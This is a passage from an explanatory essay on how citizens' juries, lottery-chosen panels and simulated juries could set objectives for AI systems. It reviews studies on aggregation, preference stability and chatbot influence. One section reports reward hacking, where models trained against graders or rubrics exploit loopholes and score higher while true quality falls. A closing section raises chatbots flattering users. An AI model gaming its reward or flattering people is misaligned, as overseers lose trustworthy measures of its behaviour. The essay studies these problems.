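The charities' clients, who ate the food, had no votes. The researchers relied on the charities' staff to represent them, partly because the clients knew little about how the food arrived. The participants were also nearly all white. A citizens' jury chosen by lottery would have drawn on a wider public, but its members might have known less about delivering food across Pittsburgh.

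Robertson and Salehi cite this project among methods that collect and combine individual preferences, which they consider insufficient for democratic control of an algorithm. Lee and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they took the factors in the models from earlier interviews with the same kinds of people. But they kept only factors that came up often and had reliable data.

### Choosing the members of a simulated jury

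In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) also model individuals, but let the system's operator decide whose models count. Their example is software that detects toxic comments. They used a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, people disagreed 36% of the time. A standard classifier learns one answer for everyone, usually the majority's.

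Gordon and colleagues' system instead predicts how each of those people would rate a new comment. The operator chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median of these averages. It can also report the percentage of juries that would call the comment toxic.

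On a scale from 0 to 4, the new system's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier's average error was highest for Black raters, at 1.12, and the new system reduced this to 0.65. A version given raters' demographic groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81 across all raters, which is good evidence that one member of a group can't represent the rest.

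Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found in the original data. Using them changed the classification of 14% of comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better.

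The operator's freedom to choose jurors is also the main danger. Suppose six jurors would rate a comment at 0.8 and the other six at 1.1, and the system removes anything whose average is above 1. The average is 0.95, so the comment stays. Replacing three of the lenient jurors with strict ones raises the average to 1.025, and the comment is removed. The system can automatically search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses a decision, which helps show how much the decision depends on who the jurors are. But a company could use the same tool to find a jury that gives the answer it wants. Gordon and colleagues defend the use of their method "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

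### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

A lottery leaves the company with less freedom. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied the selection method of citizens' assemblies to people who had already rated chatbot replies. They used the LEXIMIN algorithm, which assigns a probability to every panel that meets the quotas so that the lowest individual chance of selection is as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

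Imagine a panel of two that needs one person from the valley and one from the town, and also one person under 40 and one over 40. Six people volunteer:

| Volunteer | Home | Age | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Valley | Under 40 | 25% |
| Ben | Valley | Over 40 | 75% |
| Carl | Town | Over 40 | 25% |
| Dina, Ed and Fay | Town | Under 40 | 25% each |

Only four panels meet the quotas: Ana with Carl, or Ben with one of Dina, Ed or Fay. LEXIMIN gives each panel a 25% chance. Any other set of probabilities would leave somebody with less than a 25% chance of being selected. Ben's chance is three times as high as the others' because he is on three of the four panels.

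Sana and colleagues trained models in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and used only its members' ratings. For the "soft panel", they used everyone's ratings but weighted each person by their chance of selection, so Ben would count three times as much as Ana. In both cases, rating more replies gave a person no extra influence. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard panel's objective over all the panels the lottery might draw.

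The data came from PRISM, a collection of ratings with details about the raters. The lottery chose 145 of the 1,394 raters to match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, ethnicity, religion and education. Sana and colleagues trained small Llama models and compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions about Huang and colleagues' public constitution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged which answers best fitted the constitution.

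Sana and colleagues also trained a baseline model on everyone's unweighted ratings, so people who supplied more comparisons had more influence on it. The largest hard-panel model beat this baseline in 61.8% of comparisons and beat a model trained on PRISM's representative American subset in 57.6%. The soft-panel model beat the baseline in only 52.0%.

The difference between 61.8% and 52.0% is hard to explain by representation alone, since the hard and soft panels have the same objective on average. The single panel Sana and colleagues drew may have happened to suit the constitution. Repetition may also have contributed, because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard-panel model trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times and the soft-panel model about twice. The order of the models stayed the same when Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel model for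 fewer steps. But their main comparison includes no model trained on a random group of 145 raters, which would help to separate the effect of the quotas from that of a small dataset. Repetition can't explain the soft panel's small advantage over the baseline, because those two models trained on the same comparisons. But that advantage may come partly from limiting the influence of people who supplied many comparisons, not only from matching the population.

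Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The quotas covered characteristics such as age and religion but not country, so a retired British Protestant could fill a place meant to represent retired American Protestants. The raters judged replies in their own conversations with chatbots, without hearing from witnesses or one another, so the experiment tests a citizens' jury's selection by lottery but not its deliberation. Even representative raters would not prevent the distortion that Gölz and colleagues describe, because the training still fitted one model to the pooled comparisons.

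### What deliberation can change

Deliberation might make the choice of rule unimportant. Suppose Carl explains that plan A would leave his mother without a doctor, and Ana and Ben each lower their score for A from 9 to 7. Plan B now wins on the sum, by 17 to 15, as well as on the product and the minimum. Only a majority vote still selects A. If Ana and Ben each lowered their score to 5, all three jurors would prefer B and every rule would select it.

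Jurors don't need to agree on everything to avoid the discursive dilemma. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the dilemma cannot arise if jurors can be ordered along a line, such as from most to least cautious, so that for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Suppose discussion persuades Carl that the chatbot is unfair as well as unsafe. The jurors now line up as Ana, Ben and Carl, and the majority finds the chatbot safe but unfair and rejects it. When an odd number of jurors line up this way, the majority's judgements are those of the middle juror, here Ben, so they are as consistent as his.

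List and Pettit mention deliberation as one way to bring people's judgements into such an order, but note doubts about whether it works. Agreement rose only modestly in the Habermas Machine experiments, which is not encouraging on this point. Deliberation can also reveal disagreement. Two jurors who both want a "fair share" for the valley may discover that they mean different things by it, and the jury then needs a rule for combining their judgements even though they had seemed to agree.

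An organiser can find out how much the rule matters by recording each juror's scores before and after the discussion and applying several rules to both sets. If all the rules select the same plan from the later scores, the developer can use any of them. If not, the jury also has to decide how much a large gain for most people can justify a loss for a few. Jurors who know which plan each rule selects will be tempted to choose the rule that suits them, so the organiser should ask them about this trade-off before showing them the results, using an example unrelated to the clinic.

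## Checking that the objective says what the jury meant

Once the organisers have settled on weights, limits and an aggregation rule, the developer has an objective that software can maximise. Its fidelity is the degree to which it ranks cases as the jury would on reflection. If it orders 90 of 100 pairs of cases as the jury would, its fidelity is 90% by a simple count. But the ten mistakes matter far more if they involve homes with ventilators than if they involve cases the jury would rank almost equally.

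Organisers see only the answers jurors give on particular days, after a particular discussion. They cannot observe what jurors would think after perfect reflection, so every test of whether the objective matches what the jury meant relies on a substitute, and each test misses some kinds of error.

### A weight that doesn't settle the choice

Suppose a jury cares about two goals, each scored from 0 to 1. Policy P scores 0.8 on the first goal and 0.4 on the second, and policy Q scores 0.5 and 0.7. If *w* is the weight on the first goal:

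score of P = 0.8*w* + 0.4 × (1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.4*w*

score of Q = 0.5*w* + 0.7 × (1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.2*w*

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.5. Suppose the jurors' answers imply a weight of 0.43, give or take 0.1.

| Weight | Score of P | Score of Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.532 | 0.634 | Q |
| 0.43 | 0.572 | 0.614 | Q |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.600 | Tie |
| 0.53 | 0.612 | 0.594 | P |

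Software given only the 0.43 would choose Q every time, although the jury has not settled the matter. If all weights from 0.33 to 0.53 are equally likely, the jury's true weight has a 15% chance of favouring P. If the 0.1 is instead the standard deviation of a bell curve, the chance is 24%, so organisers need to specify what "give or take" means.

Q is still the safer choice by the jurors' own values. Within this range, choosing Q by mistake loses at most 0.018 points, while choosing P by mistake could lose 0.102. But a small difference in score can mean a large difference for the people who would gain under P. The organisers could describe both policies to the jurors and ask which they prefer. How precisely a jury must state its weights depends on the options. If the switch came at 0.7, Q would score higher across the whole range and the organisers wouldn't need to ask.

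### Five tests and what they miss

Researchers most often test a formula by fitting it to some of a person's answers and counting how many of the rest it predicts. The heart transplant weights predicted about 76%. This test can expose the wrong kind of formula, such as a weighted sum fitted to a juror who has a firm threshold, but not a gap in the questions. If no question mentions quality of life, a formula that ignores it could predict every answer. People's inconsistency also limits how well any formula can predict their answers. If a juror gives their usual answer to hard questions 86% of the time, no formula can be expected to predict more than 86% of those answers. Organisers need to repeat some questions to find this limit.

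Jurors can also review the decisions that the objective would produce. They may recognise a bad result that they could not have foreseen, so this is a good test for missing considerations. But they may approve a decision out of politeness, or because they can't think of a better one. Organisers can check for this by mixing in decisions from a rival objective without telling jurors which are which. If jurors approve 90% of the decisions from their own objective and 88% of the rival's, their approval is little evidence that the objective captures what they meant. Jurors can also miss rare failures. If the objective goes wrong in 1% of cases, jurors who review 50 random cases have only about a 40% chance of seeing a failure, and they would need to review about 300 to raise that to 95%. Organisers can find failures more efficiently by showing jurors cases on which two plausible objectives disagree.

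Asking jurors the same questions again some weeks later shows which answers depended on a passing mood or on who spoke last. It won't reveal a misunderstanding that a juror still has. A changed answer may also be an improvement on the first.

Another check is to have a second team convert the verdict into an objective without seeing the first team's work. The organisers should compare the resulting decisions rather than the weights, because the same trade-off can produce different weights on different scales. If one team turns the valley's "fair share" into half a day a month and the other into five days, the jury's wording was loose enough that the programmers made the choice. Agreement is weaker evidence that the objective says what the jury meant, because both teams may have used a weighted sum out of habit. OpenAI did something similar when it used two methods to turn the same public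 feedback into rules. A researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

Finally, organisers can put the same question to a second jury, as the ICO did in Manchester and Coventry, to test whether the verdict depends on who is on the jury. If the two disagree, the test can't show which was right, and both views may be reasonable. Juries that agree may still have picked up the same mistake from the same witnesses. The test also doesn't check whether the verdict was converted correctly into an objective function.

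### The same question on another day

Most studies that turn moral choices into formulas ask each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared in every session with the layout shuffled so that people were less likely to notice. In the larger of the two experiments, 52 of the 82 recruits answered enough questions for the researchers to analyse.

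Participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided the group. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

On one of the divisive pairs, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar priority, which suggests that they found these cases close.

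Close calls are the most informative questions for measuring weights, but people are least likely to repeat their answers to them. The program in the heart transplant study looked for cases that a participant might find nearly equal, so it relied on the least consistent answers.

Wavering can also change a jury's verdict, so a narrow vote is weak evidence of what even the same jury would decide if it voted again. Suppose 11 of 21 jurors usually favour one patient and 10 the other, and each juror independently gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The jury would choose the second patient about 41% of the time. If the usual split were 15 to 6, it would do so only about 2% of the time.

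Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. This gap probably understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with each other. Part of the disagreement between one person's models comes from fitting each model to so few answers. Even when the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. The comparison between people also used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, and the extra data probably made different people look more alike than single-session models would have.

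A later and larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of questions about more complicated patients, who differed in up to eight ways. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models fitted to sessions further apart agreed slightly less (correlation −0.12).

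Some people increasingly relied on the one factor they considered most important, while others kept shifting their weights from session to session. Individual models made more mistakes about the least stable people. One common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable group.

Keswani and colleagues ask which answers a developer should use when people change their minds. Someone who considers fewer factors by the fifth session may have worked out what matters, which would make the later answers better, or may just be tired, which would favor the earlier ones. A developer can't tell which from the choices alone, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons for their choices.

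The organisers of a citizens' jury are well placed to ask jurors why their answers changed. If a juror stops penalising heavy drinkers because a doctor has corrected a mistaken prediction, the developer should use the new answer. If the juror can't explain the change, the organisers could ask again or treat the case as a tie. Neither study included deliberation, and most people who started the larger one did not complete three valid sessions. It is therefore unknown whether hearing witnesses for four days would make jurors' answers steadier.

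### How optimisation magnifies small errors

An objective can pass all five tests and still fail when software maximises it, because the tests mostly use ordinary cases while an optimiser searches for extreme ones. Suppose a chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one that scores highest. The score is exactly right for 999 replies in 1,000, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other reply is worthless but scores 1.1 because of a loophole in the objective.

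| Drafts per message | Average score of the reply sent | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

The loophole hardly matters with ten drafts, but with 1,000 the chatbot sends a worthless reply 63% of the time, even though the average score is higher than with ten. A test on 65 random replies, the number that experts rated in *Chain of Alignment*, would have only a 6% chance of including one that used the loophole.

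*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, in which a reward overrates every output by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged. Errors do damage when they favour particular behaviour. For example, a grader that overrates long replies trains a chatbot to ramble.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in reward models, which developers train to score replies. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between the score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before.

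Written criteria have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers, with a weaker model as the grader. Every 20 training steps, that grader and a stronger one scored the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. In the main medical run, the score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker grader kept rising, to 72%. In the science run, the score from the stronger grader fell about 22 points from its peak.

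The researchers then dropped a random share of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on easily satisfying any one of them. Dropping about half of them reduced the fall in the science run from 21.5 points to 16.4, a useful improvement for a simple change, but most of the decline remained.

A better grader solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical criteria with a strong grader, then used three leading AI models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

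The judges were the same in both comparisons, so the criteria probably caused the reversal. About 90% of the criteria's weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and about 9% to penalising faults. However, all the judges were language models, and the researchers trained only one model for each set-up.

A jury could easily write a list with the same imbalance, since the public's principles in the 2023 constitution trial had it too. Organisers could ask jurors to describe a reply that follows every principle but is still terrible, then add rules against what they describe. Organisers should also show jurors replies from the system at several stages of training. If jurors start to like the replies less while the score is still rising, the developer should stop training.

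### Simulated jurors

Few juries could meet often enough to do all this, let alone judge every reply in a training run. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a substitute in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). He suggested recording real mini-publics as they discuss questions of value and training a language model to imitate the participants.

Developers would collect difficult questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to a controversial request. People from varied backgrounds would discuss them, using AI assistants to look up facts. Each person would also write a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that influence their views. A model would learn to predict what a person with a given background would contribute. For a new question, several copies of the model, each given a different background, would simulate a discussion, and an aggregation rule would turn the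 result into an answer.

Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that a user could press to object to it. This would start a simulated mini-public, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with the reply, the case could go to a person for review and then be used in training.

Leike suggests two ways to test the simulation. Participants could rate how well the model represents them, or researchers could compare its verdicts with those of real mini-publics on the same questions. He considers the comparison closest to what matters, but also the most expensive. He also expects models to find it hard to imitate people changing their minds, which is a large part of a jury's purpose.

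*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) describes a simpler "citizen assembly". For each question, the method uses census data to create imaginary citizens with characteristics such as age, gender and occupation. A language model answers as each citizen, choosing between two outcomes, and the share of votes becomes a training target for another model. If 70 of 100 citizens choose the first outcome, the target is 70%.

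The two stages are creating imaginary citizens and collecting their votes, so this resembles an opinion poll more than an assembly. Adding citizens reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a stereotype that the model applies to every farmer or every pensioner. Because the citizens are imaginary, no one can ask them whether the model voted correctly for them.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where real users can make that check. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views and joins deliberations on their behalf, often without consulting them first. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank one another's proposals, and the Schulze method determines the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

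When Low and colleagues studied the site, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

This suggests that agents sometimes fill gaps in their notes with the language model's typical answer. But only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the users who completed them may have been unusual. Variety is also only an indirect sign of accuracy, since an agent could write something distinctive that its user doesn't believe.

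Uniformity would hurt minorities most. Enríquez and colleagues cite several studies that found minority views are often under-represented in models' training text and in the summaries models write. So a simulated jury could match real juries on most questions but repeatedly fail on the ones that matter to a small group. If it agreed with real juries 95% of the time, it would still get 50,000 of every million decisions wrong, and those mistakes might fall mainly on the same people. An organiser should check the simulated jury's accuracy separately for each group and each kind of question.

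### Scale without participation

The case for simulating a jury is strongest for small decisions that no real jury will hear. Leike estimates that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could convene one for each of the millions of judgements involved in training a chatbot. Without a simulation, the grading model would make those judgements using whatever values it had learned in training. A rough imitation of a jury might be better, and it would produce a transcript that critics could read. They could also rerun the discussion with different participants to see whether the answer changed.

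However, being able to predict a verdict doesn't give a simulated jury the right to make one. If a pollster could forecast every election perfectly, people would still have reason to insist on voting. Steingrüber and Baum's argument from coercion has the same implication, because it relies on affected people having a say, and a simulated jury gives them none. Leike acknowledges that the lack of real participation is a major weakness, and adds that nobody can be held responsible when a simulated panel makes a bad decision.

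In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) raise the deeper objection that a group's will has no definite form until some procedure expresses it. Polls, elections and assemblies each produce a reasonable picture of that will, and the pictures can differ. They think AI summaries can help a public understand itself but should not be used to make binding decisions.

If they are right, a developer can't claim that a simulation has captured what the public wants. It could at most show that the simulation predicts what a particular kind of jury would say after hearing particular witnesses, which can be tested. Simulated juries would still be useful for searching thousands of cases to find the ones where the simulated jurors disagree with each other or with the objective. Real jurors could then decide those cases, along with a random sample of the rest in case the simulation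 is wrong even where its jurors agree.

### Deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence

AI can also influence the real jurors who are supposed to check it. If a juror reviews an objective with help from a chatbot, the juror may end up agreeing because the chatbot changed their mind. The organisers would then need a way to tell helpful influence from manipulation.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as the standard for judging a chatbot's influence on opinion. Poll participants hear balanced evidence and opposing views, so their changes of opinion are more likely to be reasonable. If conversations with a chatbot move opinion in the same direction on the same proposals, that is some evidence that the chatbot's influence is also benign. People can use this test without first agreeing on which direction is right.

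The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and AI chatbots from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes, while the rest talked to it about travel.

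People who discussed the topic changed their ratings by about 1 point out of 10 on average. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, for both the American policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such link among people who had talked about travel. This is good evidence that the content of the conversations affected people's ratings, and not just the act of answering the questions twice. The six models had very similar effects.

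Opinions also spread out after the chatbot conversations. Their standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The increase was not clearly larger than among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the chatbots may not have caused it. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

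The difference exposes a weakness in comparing averages. Suppose half a group rates a proposal 3 and the other half rates it 7:

| | Sceptics | Supporters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| After a deliberative poll | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| After a flattering chatbot | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose average opinion rises by one point with both the poll and the chatbot, but the poll persuades some sceptics while the chatbot only encourages people who already agreed. Hewitt and colleagues found that the link with the polls also held within groups defined by party or by starting opinion, so such an extreme difference is unlikely here. A benchmark that reported only averages could still miss it in another model.

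Any faults in the polls also become faults in the standard. If the briefings left out an important fact, a chatbot that supplied it would look worse for moving people the other way. Polls also go out of date, especially on AI. And a similar shift in opinion doesn't show that people had similar reasons, because a false claim can push opinion in the same direction as a good argument.

Deliberative polls are therefore a reasonable standard for deciding which conversations to investigate, but a poor one for certifying that a model is safe to use in a citizens' jury. An organiser would also want to know whether the model's claims were true and whether jurors could explain their new views without its help. Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to use the benchmark as a training target. A model trained to match the polls would be rewarded for moving average opinion by the right amount, whether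 it used evidence or flattery.
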